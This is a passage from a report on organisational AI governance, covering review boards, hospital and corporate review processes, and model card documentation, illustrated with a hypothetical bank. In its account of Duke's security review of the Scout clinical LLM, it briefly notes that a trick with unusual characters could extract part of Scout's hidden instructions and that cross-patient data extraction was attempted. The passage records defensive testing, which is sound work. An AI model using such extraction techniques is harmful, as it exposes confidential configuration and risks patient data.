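More recent evidence on jobs is thin. *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports that ethics-focused roles, such as AI ethicists and algorithmic auditors, fell from 58% of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025. These are shares of a changing total, so the number of ethics jobs may not have fallen. It would have stayed the same if the whole field had grown a little more than sevenfold. Some people may also do similar work under titles such as "AI governance manager".

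The work can be hard on the people who do it. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics programme because he expected that he would have to tell a team to cancel a launch and would have no protection if he did. Other interviewees said that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds were more exposed to this pressure. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by October 2020.

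A required review should make such warnings less risky, because raising a problem becomes part of somebody's job. The review may also outlast the team that created it. If Calder dismissed Nina after its validators had adopted her test, they could keep running it. This seems a strong reason to attach a check to an established review, but none of these studies tracked whether a review survived the loss of its team.

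### Companies without a responsible AI team

Many small firms have nobody like Nina. Crockett and colleagues (2021), in a study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, found that staff at start-ups and small businesses knew they ought to check their models for bias or explain how the models worked, but the pressure to survive left them little room to do either.

Suppose the supplier of Calder's transaction score has 20 employees and enough cash for six months. A one-month delay would use up a sixth of the time it has left. The threat of a fine may do little to make it accept that delay. If the firm is worth $1 million, its owners can lose no more than that, whether a failure costs $5 million or $10 million. Cutting the chance of losing everything from 2% to 1% is worth $10,000 to them, so even a two-week delay could look too expensive.

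Small firms have an advantage in revising their principles. At the supplier, the person who writes the principles might sit beside the person who trains the model, or be the same person. The start-ups that Ruster and Davis studied could make changes as they worked, without waiting for a central policy team. But with so few staff, the person who judges a fairness test may also be the one who promised a customer a delivery date.

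Free software can do some of a specialist team's work. Toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 calculate fairness measures automatically, and practitioners told researchers that such toolkits made it easier to start. But the firm still has to work out which measure suits its product. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues in which many practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to use the ones they picked to show that their model was fair. A firm could also hire a consultant, but it would first have to know it had a problem worth paying for.

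Customers may have more influence than any of these. Deng and colleagues report that some leading firms now include responsible AI criteria when they buy software. Calder could refuse to renew the supplier's contract until the two companies had used the bank's data to compare the transaction score across groups of applicants. A supplier with 20 employees might worry more about losing Calder's business than about a fine, and the bank could act before a failure occurred.

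## What review boards do and when they can stop a launch

If Calder Bank makes Nina's fairness test compulsory, somebody still has to decide what happens to a model that fails it. Some organisations give this decision to a review board. Hadley and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of such boards, based on 17 interviews they held between July and September 2023. The table lists the eight boards their interviewees described, five of which could stop a launch.

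### Eight boards compared

| Board | Members | What it reviews | How it decides | How it measures success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, people from companies and non-profits | Depends on the risk | Advises only | Not specified |
| Technology | At least one technical person and one who studies technology's effects on people | Documents | Advises only | Not yet chosen |
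| Health A | One-third are leaders, such as a lead data scientist | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals, and issues caught before deployment |
| Health B | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and medicine | Documents | Unanimous vote | Not yet chosen |
| Health C | A regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, with others as needed | Everything | The co-chairs decide | Tools registered, reviews done and their outcomes |
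| Health D | Clinicians | Whatever developers ask it to review | Advises only | Not specified |
| Finance A | Model risk officers, with data scientists as needed | Everything, in more depth if the risk is higher | Consensus | Overdue findings |
| Finance B | Model risk officers, with data scientists as needed | Everything, in more depth if the risk is higher | Consensus | No public failures |

All four boards that reviewed everything could also refuse a system. The advisory boards reviewed less. Health D saw only what developers chose to bring, so a team in a hurry could skip review, much as it could under the optional review in Nina's sequence. Health B could stop a launch but read only documents, which may make a system look better than a test would.

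Eight boards are too few to show whether a wide scope leads to the power to stop a launch or the other way round. An organisation that worries about its algorithms might give its board both at once. The banks also started ahead of the others, because their supervisors already expected them to have models independently validated.

Approval times varied widely. One interviewee in finance said that low-risk models could pass almost instantly, while complex ones took two weeks to a month. An interviewee in health said that a tool used with electronic patient records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Even five seven-week checkpoints would take only 35 weeks, so much of that year may go to the developers' own work between checkpoints.

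Most of the boards did not meet often. Four interviewees, all in health or finance, described a process based mainly on written reports, with a smaller team meeting when necessary. One organisation used to make every developer present to the board, but stopped because it could not coordinate people's calendars. Two of the larger boards, with 12 or more members, assigned three or four of them to each review. Two organisations had plenty of volunteers, but a third struggled to get reviews back on time because its volunteers had other jobs to do first.

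Hadley and colleagues chose to interview technical staff rather than managers, so their interviewees may not have known about decisions made above them. The study does not report whether an executive could overrule a board, or how many systems any board refused.

### What helps a board and what gets in its way

The most common answer, given by ten of the 17 interviewees, was that responsible AI governance works best when an organisation adds it to bodies or methods it already has. Support from leaders, developers' willingness to take part and an existing culture of regulation came next, with six mentions each. Eight interviewees had a board, so at least two of the ten were not describing a board of their own. The answers are informed opinions about governance in general, and nobody compared boards that had these advantages with boards that lacked them.

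The main obstacle was money, which 13 interviewees mentioned. Seven said people saw governance as a loss because it slowed development, a complaint that fits the incentives of Calder's product team. Three worried that review structures would be vulnerable in a downturn. But two interviewees, from finance and health, said their organisations would not compromise on governance even when it was expensive, because patients and customers came first and the organisation's reputation depended on them.

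Six interviewees also had trouble holding anyone responsible, especially where the board had no power to refuse a launch. Seven mentioned suppliers, who have no standard way to report on the safety of what they sell.

### A hospital tool from trial to launch

Duke Health, a group of hospitals and clinics in North Carolina, has published an unusual amount about its reviews. Its committee for Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) oversaw 52 algorithms in 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. The committee has subcommittees for regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* also lists leaders from innovation and nursing among the members.

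The procedure has four phases. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes the first two, in which developers test a model on past data and then run it silently on current patients, a hospital's version of a shadow test. The procedure includes checkpoints along the way, which *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* compares to regulatory stop points.

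Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft checklist for a faster route, shows the kind of evidence reviewers look for. A team might compare the tool's results with the medical charts of a small group of patients, explain what harm a false alarm or a missed case could do, and propose a schedule for monitoring. The list also includes criteria for updating or withdrawing the tool. Agreeing on these criteria before launch is sensible because giving up a tool is harder once staff rely on it.

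*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one system, Scout, got through review. Scout uses a language model to answer questions about a patient's record and links each statement to its source. The paper comes from the Duke institute that built Scout.

Scout began with a randomised trial in seven specialties from September to December 2025. Staff finished tasks in 37.6% less time, and their accuracy met the standard the researchers had set in advance. The researchers also checked 187 of Scout's statements by hand and found no invented content, though a sample of that size can't rule out a true error rate of up to about 1.6%.

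From January to April 2026, Duke's information security office examined whether patient data could leak and whether people could misuse the model. Its testers tried to extract one patient's data while working in another's record, and failed. But the office found four problems:

- An early standalone version relied on the main records system to decide who could see which patient, and did not enforce this itself.
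- A trick with unusual characters could reveal more of Scout's hidden instructions than its builders intended.
- One access group had passed 500 users, too many for the existing method of checking who still needed access.
- Nobody outside the project could independently verify the logs of what users asked.

The builders dealt with all four before the wider release. The security office gave its approval on 3 April, and the compliance office and the ABCDS committee confirmed theirs on 27 April. On 9 July, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 staff accounts, whose holders first had to take a course of about 11 minutes.

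The review therefore led to changes in Scout but did not reject it. The ABCDS committee's contribution is less clear, because the security office raised the four problems and Yeh and colleagues do not report what the committee asked for.

Staff also kept using Scout throughout the review. The limited launch had 213 users by the end of 2025. Access then spread to departments such as the cancer and transplant centres, and 867 people had tried it by the day before the full launch. This made the review easier for the builders to accept, because they could keep working while they waited for approval. It also means some people probably used Scout before the builders had fixed its faults.

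Those early users had given written consent under a research protocol approved by an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants. Such boards are useful for a trial, but none of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees thought they were enough to govern AI. The boards generally cover only research, often exempt data projects, and are not designed to monitor a tool for years.

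### How often hospitals refuse a tool

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes how UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, reviews proposed tools. A central committee receives every proposal on a form, with the basic questions filled in by the person who wants the tool. If the committee takes the proposal further, it appoints a subcommittee of specialists, who must complete the form before the tool can be approved.

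By August 2022, this system had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one "successful non-deployment" across nine applications. The tool that was not deployed had performed too poorly in testing to enter clinical care. The committee therefore refused one of 11 launch decisions, or 9%, but with so few decisions the underlying rate could be from below 1% to about 40%. Some of the ten deployments were new versions of tools the committee already knew, which may be easier to approve.

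The retired tools, by contrast, had worked. One predicted which days would be busy in an emergency department, so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital increased its regular staffing and no longer needed the forecast. UW Health's subcommittees keep meeting after a launch partly to notice changes like this.

Liao and colleagues are confident that the committee sees the tools UW Health builds itself. They are less sure that it sees purchased software in which an algorithm is only one feature and the supplier does not advertise it, and the committee can't refuse software it doesn't know about.

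### Reviews at a drug company and a start-up

The drug company AstraZeneca had the same problem on a larger scale. It published principles for ethical AI in November 2020, let each part of the business design its own procedures, and created an "AI resolution board" to review high-risk uses. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the company for 12 months, attending meetings and interviewing 18 people. The paper discloses that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research.

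Mökander and Floridi do not say how many systems the board reviewed, changed or refused. They focus on an audit in late 2021, in which an outside firm assessed whether the company was following its principles. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, or three to four people working full time. The auditors read documents and questioned managers and developers but did not test any AI system. This surprised some staff, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

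Such a review can stall when an outside partner holds the model's training data. In one audit, the employee in the meeting could not answer the auditors' question about the data, and had already tried and failed to get access to it from the partner. The study does not record what happened to the model. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company holds its own systems to stricter rules than its suppliers' systems, teams may send their riskiest projects to outside suppliers.

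AstraZeneca also had no full list of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to suggest which projects to examine. Staff disagreed about what counted as AI. One manager insisted that their team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistics. The company settled the matter with examples instead of a definition. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to different groups in a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test.

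The audit prompted managers to talk to their teams about the principles even before it began. This benefit may fade once the auditors leave. Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the process and did not measure whether any AI system behaved better afterwards.

A firm with ten developers can hardly staff a review board. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a start-up that makes training and support software for industrial sites and relies on one AI governance officer, Jarvers. In November 2025, he gathered eight colleagues for a 90-minute workshop on 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The firm's products were not in the act's high-risk categories, but its leaders wanted to prepare.

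The researchers followed three of the resulting tasks for eight weeks. The largest was to record what the AI system did at each step. Two developers spent about 32 hours on it over two days. When they hit a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer gave them only one more day because a customer was waiting for a delivery. They finished in time, and engineers could now trace errors that customers had struggled to describe. The records still identified only the customer's organisation, but the act requires some high-risk systems to identify the individuals who verify results.

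The second task, checking whether users knew they were dealing with AI, took two hours and required no change to the product. The third, drawing diagrams of the system's structure, took eight hours, and the developers saw negligible value in it except for compliance. Only the first task changed the software, and none of the three led anyone to refuse a launch.

The developers welcomed the recording system because they already wanted it for finding bugs. After the workshop, seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time. The participants gave their names on the survey and a colleague of theirs ran the study, so their more favorable comments about the workshop should be read with some caution.

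### What a board can count

Nearly all of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees found it difficult to define success for a board, because nobody can observe the failures it prevents. One interviewee said that responsible AI staff were often among the first to be fired because the usual performance measures did not capture their work.

Boards tend to count what is easy to count, and no interviewee could name a number that would mean success. The number of reviews shows how busy a board is, but it shows how much the board covers only if the organisation knows how many systems it has. Sixty reviews would be excellent if Calder had 60 models but worrying if it had 200.

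The number of issues caught is more informative, but a rise or fall in it can mislead. If Calder's board catches 12 serious faults one year and four the next, the product teams may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking carefully.

Calder could ask two reviewers to examine the same models separately to better estimate how many faults remain. If the first finds 12 faults, the second finds ten, and six appear on both lists, the second reviewer has found half of the first one's faults. If she has also found about half of all faults, there are about 20 in total. The two have found 16 between them, so about four remain. This estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see, which is quite likely when both reviewers have the same training.

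Counting overdue findings, as one of the bank boards does, shows whether teams respond to a review, so it guards against decoupling better than counting reviews does. But Calder could bring the count to zero by extending every deadline or by closing findings without fixing anything. It would help to record how many findings led to a change in the model and how many ended with a manager accepting the risk.

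The other bank board treats a lack of public failures as success. In the earlier Calder example, each launch had a 2% chance of a costly failure without a review and a 1% chance with one. Over 20 launches, the chance of having no costly failures would be 67% without reviews and 82% with them. A year without failures is therefore weak evidence that the board helps.

Failures can also go unnoticed, particularly in hospitals. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, point out that patients, who often spot safety problems first, seldom know that an AI tool was involved in their care. Staff may blame an error on something else. Joyce and colleagues suggest adding an AI flag to existing incident reports and giving users a simple button for reporting odd results. A hospital that did this would probably record more AI incidents at first, so a board that measured itself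 by that count would look worse even though its reporting had improved.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals examine individual AI failures in depth, in meetings like those where doctors discuss deaths and complications. Each review would produce a corrective action, a person responsible for it and a follow-up plan. A board could learn from a handful of these reviews why it missed a fault, which it can't learn from any of its counts.

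Even the number of launches a board refuses is hard to interpret. A board that never refuses one may be approving them without scrutiny, or teams may fear it enough to fix their models before they apply.

### A committee or one accountable officer

Four of the 17 interviewees said their organisation gave one person the power to approve algorithms, often someone with a title such as chief data officer. The advantages were speed and clear responsibility. But interviewees said that one person might know too little about some subjects, be overworked, have a conflict of interest, or leave a gap when they changed jobs. The start-up faced this last risk because, before the workshop, its AI governance existed mostly in Jarvers's head and in documents his colleagues rarely consulted.

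Interviewees generally preferred a committee. Of the nine who didn't have one, seven thought it would be promising for their organisation, and one said their organisation was too small.

Whether a committee is safer than an officer depends partly on how it votes. In a hypothetical case, each reviewer at Calder has a 40% chance of noticing a serious fault in a bad model and a 5% chance of objecting to a good one, and votes without talking to the others.

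| Who decides | Bad models stopped | Good models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 40% | 5% |
| Five members, majority needed to approve | 32% | 0.1% |
| Five members, all needed to approve | 92% | 23% |

The majority vote stops fewer bad models than the single officer does, because a member who sees the fault is usually outvoted. Requiring unanimity stops nearly all the bad models but also blocks almost a quarter of the good ones. Discussion can improve on both rules. If the privacy expert can explain a fault to four colleagues who missed it, the committee can use what each member knows without accepting every mistaken objection. This is a reason for boards that work mainly in writing to meet about difficult cases.

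Three of the four organisations with a powerful officer also had a board. In the government organisation, the board could only advise, but an individual had the power to approve algorithms. An advisory board may therefore have more influence than its formal status suggests if the person it advises can stop a launch and tends to listen.

Joyce and colleagues say that clear accountability for each tool is essential and often lacking. They recommend that every tool have one owner who understands the work it affects and another who understands the technology, with a separate team to oversee them. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* likewise calls for a named clinical owner and an oversight body with a wide range of expertise. Having both named owners and an oversight group seems better than having only one or the other. A committee's range of expertise is most useful before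 a launch, when there is time to discuss the model. After the launch, somebody has to be ready to notice a fault at any hour and switch the model off, which a committee is poorly suited to do.

### Bureaucracy and review in proportion to risk

Seven of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said that people saw these reviews as more bureaucracy. The complaint has some merit. At AstraZeneca, AI systems help detect safety problems with new drugs, so a slow review of such a system could put patients at risk.

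The usual solution is to review more dangerous systems more thoroughly. Three interviewees said their organisations did this, and AstraZeneca sorts systems into low, medium and high risk according to the harm they could do and how far they act without human judgement. If Calder has 60 models and spends 30 hours reviewing each, it needs 1,800 hours. If it instead spends one hour on each of 40 low-risk models, 30 hours on each of 15 medium-risk models and 120 hours on each of five high-risk models, the total falls to 1,090 hours, even though the high-risk models get four times as much review time as before.

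How much review a model gets then depends on who assigns its risk level. A product team that wants to launch quickly has a reason to call its model low-risk, and a wrong label would cut the review from 120 hours to one. Staff can also disagree honestly about the level. Mökander and Floridi found that AstraZeneca's researchers tended to think of risks to patients, while its commercial staff thought of money and contracts, so the two groups might have graded the same system differently.

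Spot checks offer limited protection. If two of Calder's 40 low-risk models are mislabeled and the board fully reviews four of the 40 at random each year, it has about a 19% chance of picking at least one of the two. A fixed rule would be more reliable. For example, any model that helps decide who gets a loan could count as high-risk, whatever its team thinks.

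## What model documentation shows

Of the eight review boards that Hadley and colleagues describe, two work from documents, so they can catch only the problems that product teams write down. The best-known format for these documents is the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a one- or two-page summary to accompany every released model.

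### A card for Calder's loan model

A model card has nine sections. The table shows how Calder's data scientists might fill them in after the repair described earlier, which made the model refuse 75 more men who would default. The table assumes that the bank knows the sex of its 2,000 test applicants.

| Section | What it asks for | Calder's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Version 2, built by the personal-loans data team; replaces the points table |
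| Intended use | Purpose, users and unsuitable uses | Estimates the chance of default on US personal loans; not for mortgages or business loans |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect results | Sex, age, race and length of credit history; no test by race because the bank lacks the data |
| Metrics | Performance measures and cut-offs, with reasons | Approval rates by group; refuses anyone above a 15% predicted chance of default |
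| Evaluation data | What the developers tested it on, and why | The latest year of loans, plus 2,000 test applicants |
| Training data | The same details for the data it learned from | Seven earlier years of loans; includes an outside supplier's score that the bank cannot inspect |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Men 52.5% approved, women 45%, women under 35 38% |
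| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken to reduce them | A wrong refusal may send someone to a more expensive lender |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | Nobody has tested the model on loans made in a recession |

The request to test combinations of groups is easy to skip, but testing them can change the result of a fairness check. Suppose half the men and half the women are under 35.

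| Approved | Under 35 | 35 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 275 of 500 (55%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 525 of 1,000 (52.5%) |
| Women | 190 of 500 (38%) | 260 of 500 (52%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |
| Both | 465 of 1,000 (46.5%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 975 of 2,000 (48.8%) |

Women's approval rate is 86% of men's, and younger applicants' rate is 91% of older applicants', so the model passes Calder's four-fifths test on sex and on age. But young women's rate is only 69% of young men's. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in its factories.

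A datasheet does a similar job for data, recording where a dataset came from and what people did to it. Calder's could have recorded how the data scientists filled in missing transaction scores, which might have alerted an engineer to the mismatch that the shadow test later found. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) reported that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun trying out the format inside product teams, and acknowledged that it would create extra work for dataset creators. Microsoft (2022) published its own template, adapted from datasheets after several years of research and pilot studies.

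Mitchell and colleagues intended the model card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the likely benefits outweighed the risks, not to decide whether the model should launch. They also warned that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and recommended using it alongside outside audits and attempts to break the model.

### How a document becomes a launch gate

For an incomplete card to block a launch, Calder would have to connect the card to the release system. Suppose the bank keeps a registry, a central catalogue from which the release system fetches every model. Engineers could program the registry to reject any model whose card has no approval rate for women under 35. A data scientist who hadn't measured that rate would then have to measure it or ask for an exception.

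If the registry checks only that a required field isn't empty, someone in a hurry can type "not applicable". Calder could prevent this for numbers by having the release system run the test and copy the result onto the card. Software is less help with a section such as "ethical considerations", where an answer can be grammatical and relevant but still useless. For those sections, the bank needs a named validator who reads the answers and has the authority to reject them.

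The approval should apply to one version of the model. Mitchell and colleagues include a card for software that scores how toxic an online comment is. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so a card written for either version would have misled users of the other. If Calder retrains its model every month, it could update the card's numbers automatically and ask the validator to sign again only when a result crosses a limit or the intended use changes.

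Most of what researchers know about model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model. The site displays each model's description file under the heading "Model card". When Bhat, Coursey and colleagues examined the site for *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2022), Hugging Face did not check the file's contents before publishing a model.

### What public cards leave out

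Many shared models have no card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of them, or 43%. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, put the share without any documentation at over 60%, although they cite earlier work for that figure and elsewhere say "over 50%". The two studies do not show that documentation has declined.

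Most models without cards have few users. In the count by Liang and colleagues, the 43% of models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026.

However, many cards are incomplete. Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which sections each card included, and found that about 74% described training, but only 17% covered limitations and 15% covered evaluation. For the 100 most popular models, those last two shares were higher, at 39% and 47%. Cards that reported test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, which can hide a failure like the one affecting Calder's younger women.

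Bhat and colleagues read 132 public documents, including 28 model cards from companies, instead of searching them for keywords. They checked each one against 22 yes-or-no questions. For 18 of the questions, fewer than half of the documents contained an answer. Only 32% listed an unsuitable use for the model, about 35% mentioned bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% described a process for dealing with an ethical problem. One company wrote in its model card that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model, but it gave no further detail, so a reader cannot tell whether this worked.

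Some model cards are good. In its card for a model that detects people in images, Nvidia warned that the model might fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in poor light. A buyer could test each warning in an afternoon.

Promoting the format seems to have achieved little by itself. Hugging Face offered a template and training materials, yet its cards contained about as much information as ordinary project descriptions that never mentioned model cards, taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. Cards from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format themselves, were more complete. Bhat and colleagues suggest that these developers were either more motivated or required to write a proper card. The audit cannot show which explanation is right, which matters to a company deciding whether to make its cards compulsory.

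Model cards are especially unlikely to cover interpretability, meaning how people can understand a model's outputs. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 80% did not mention it. These cards were probably better than average, because over 90% covered evaluation, compared with 15% in the much larger study by Liang and colleagues. Mamirov and colleagues say little about how they chose the cards.

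They also found 947 different section headings, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A launch gate can't rely on a registry to check for a section if every team gives it a different name.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with a list of 43 ethical requirements drawn from guidelines and documentation formats. Earlier researchers had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models popular in early 2025. All ten described the quality of the data or the test results. None explained how the developers would keep the model accurate after release, which is what Calder's validators would most want to know about a lending model, because borrowers take months to default.

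### Whether the numbers on a card are right

A complete card can still be wrong. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested 500 models that label text as positive, negative or neutral. About 60% of the cards reported no usable score. About 88% of the models with a usable score did worse in the researchers' tests than their cards reported, and the paper concludes that their developers overstated performance.

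A low score in these tests doesn't necessarily mean that a developer exaggerated. Most developers had not said which data they used, so Kadasi and colleagues often had to test on different data from a similar field. One German-language model ranked 12th in downloads but 266th for accuracy on the easier examples in a set of English tweets, and its developer can hardly be blamed for that. Similarly, a model that predicts defaults well on Calder's personal loans might do worse on car loans.

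The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 new Reddit comments. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. The models averaged 0.41, compared with 0.74 on their cards. Some of the drop may come from the test itself, because the people who labelled the comments often disagreed. But a company that expected 0.74 on its own customers' messages would probably get a lower score.

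For 23% of the models, the researchers could not tell which output meant "positive" and which meant "negative", because the model returned only labels such as "Label0" and "Label1" and its card did not explain them.

### Whether a better card changes what people do

Liang and colleagues ran one of the few tests of what happens when a model card improves. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared these models' weekly downloads, from three weeks before the change to three weeks after, with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

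| Batch | Models given a new card | Change in their downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November 2022 | 26 | Up 2.2%, much like the comparison models (up 2.4%) |
| Week of 14 November 2022 | 16 | Up 29.0%, with no significant change in the comparison models |

The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both batches, so the holiday does not explain the difference well. The second batch had only 16 models, so one or two that happened to become popular could account for much of the increase. The experiment is weak evidence that cards attract users, but it gives a reason to run a larger one.

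Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a model card serves the purpose of a launch gate, because a useful card can reduce them. For example, a hospital might decide not to download a model after learning from its new card that the model was unsuitable for its patients.

### What companies keep inside

Public repositories do not include the documentation companies write for their own use. Calder has no reason to publish its loan model, and Horwitz and colleagues note that private repositories hold many more models than public ones. The bank's internal model cards could be much better than those on Hugging Face, because a validator can refuse a poor one. They could also be worse, because the author expects colleagues to ask about anything unclear.

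*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) reports what practitioners said about documenting data. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft, which drew on the study for its documentation template. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) uses the study as one of its main sources on working practice. Practitioners accepted that good documentation could be worth the effort, but thought it counted for less in their evaluations and promotions than building products did. When time was short, some left questions blank or copied text from documents about other systems. Many readers skimmed a document and then asked its author for a meeting.

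Copying is a serious problem for a gate that checks only whether a card is complete. If a data scientist at Calder pasted the car-loan card into the personal-loan form, every field would be full and the registry would release the model. Software could flag text that closely matches an earlier card, though the cards for two similar models may legitimately share a paragraph.

Winecoff and Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation, reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 studies with evidence on how people use them. They chose papers for relevance rather than by fixed search rules, so another team might have picked different ones. The 22 studies include those by Bhat and by Liang, as well as the interviews with ethics staff by Winecoff, Ahlawat and Mayer, so the review partly repeats their evidence. Only eight of the 37 formats came with evidence from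 use in practice, and the review found little evidence directly linking documentation to better oversight of AI.

The review helps explain why cards are often poor. The person who writes a card usually gains least from it. A data scientist at Calder might spend an afternoon on a card that saves a validator two days, or that helps a colleague repair the model three years later. According to Winecoff and Bogen, companies typically make documentation a priority only when a regulation requires it or a client asks for it. Practitioners also tended to care more about complying with policy than about ethics itself, which leaves a gap when a new problem falls outside the policy.

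People forget why they made a choice, and reconstructing the reasons after the model is finished takes longer and produces more mistakes, so there is good reason to open the model card when the project starts. Calder's data scientists could then write down why they chose a 15% cut-off on the day they chose it, instead of trying to remember a week before launch.

A company could give the people who write documentation a stronger reason to care about it by including it in staff targets, but there is little evidence that companies have done so. Uber's readiness score is one of the most detailed sets of team measures any company has published, and it counts tests and monitoring but not documentation.

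### When somebody else writes the card

Employees who are confused by a model card can usually find its author if their own company built the model. Winecoff and Bogen point out that this becomes difficult or impossible when another organisation built it. The card may then be the only information the buyer has about the model.

Suppose Calder downloads a free open-weight language model to turn its credit model's SHAP values into letters for refused applicants. Anyone can download the numbers that an open-weight model learned in training, but usually not the data or code behind them. Chae and colleagues argue that the model cards for such models are too weak to support decisions about safety. They found some safety-related content for 75% of their 500 models, but they searched for keywords, so a card that mentioned bias only in passing could count. Many safety sections consisted of general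 warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of how anyone had tested it or what went wrong.

Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, or use another model to judge its answers, and the new model can pick up the older one's habits. If the model card does not mention this, Calder can't tell whether its letter-writing model might have inherited a habit such as softening bad news. A letter that made a refusal sound like a delay could leave the applicant without the specific reasons the law requires.

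The card may also omit the rules for using the model. Only 106 of the 500 models had cards or licences that referred to an acceptable use policy. Alibaba had published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, but neither their cards nor their licences mentioned it, so a reviewer at Calder who read only those documents would miss it. Chae and colleagues doubt that such policies always bind users, particularly where the model also comes with a standard open-source licence that allows any use, but a bank's lawyers would want to know about the conflict between the two before launch.

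A model's popularity is not a reliable guide to what its card contains. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and how much its card said about safety and permitted use. How much the card said depended far more on who developed the model. Kadasi and colleagues found that more popular models had more complete cards, but their sample of 500 included hundreds that hardly anyone had downloaded. Among models popular enough for a bank to consider, downloads may therefore be a poor way to judge documentation. In the same study, popularity was only weakly related to how well a model performed.

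Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" covering a model's ancestry, how its developers trained it to behave, and the failures they observed. This would give buyers better questions to ask, but the paper covers what cards contain, not how companies choose models. Many buyers might not read a better card either.

Calder has more influence over the supplier of its transaction score, because it can require documentation in the contract. If the supplier wants to keep its training data secret, the bank could ask for the minimum that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, basic information about how the data divide between groups. If Calder learned that only 3% of the training data came from people under 25, it would know where to test first. The contract could also require a new card whenever the supplier changes the score. Calder should still check the card's claims on its own applicants,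 since a supplier's results can be accurate and not apply to them.

### Letting software write the card

Practitioners often ask for software to do as much of this writing as possible. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tests a system that uses a language model to write a card from a model's files and any research paper about it. The paper compares the results with 48 existing cards. Of the generated cards, 54% were entirely correct, and the rest typically had an error in one section.

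This was a favourable test. The researchers started with 1,000 popular models and kept only those with long, detailed cards, and the system depended heavily on having a research paper to read. The models most in need of a card often have neither a paper nor good notes. Calder's loan model would have no published paper, though the system might be able to use the bank's validation reports instead. If the bank generated cards for all 60 of its models with the same accuracy, 27 or 28 would contain at least one error that someone would have to find.

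A second tool from the same researchers only rearranges an existing card into standard sections. It lost a median of 4.5% of the original information and put content in the wrong place in 1.9% of sections. This seems a sensible use of a language model, because it addresses the inconsistent headings that Mamirov and colleagues found and leaves the content to the people who wrote the card.

The generated cards matched human ones least well in sections that needed judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Winecoff and Bogen similarly argue that the reasons behind a design decision are hard to document automatically and often essential for judging harm. Software can extract the 15% cut-off from Calder's code, but the code doesn't show that the managers considered 20% and rejected it because they were worried about lending to people who would struggle to repay.

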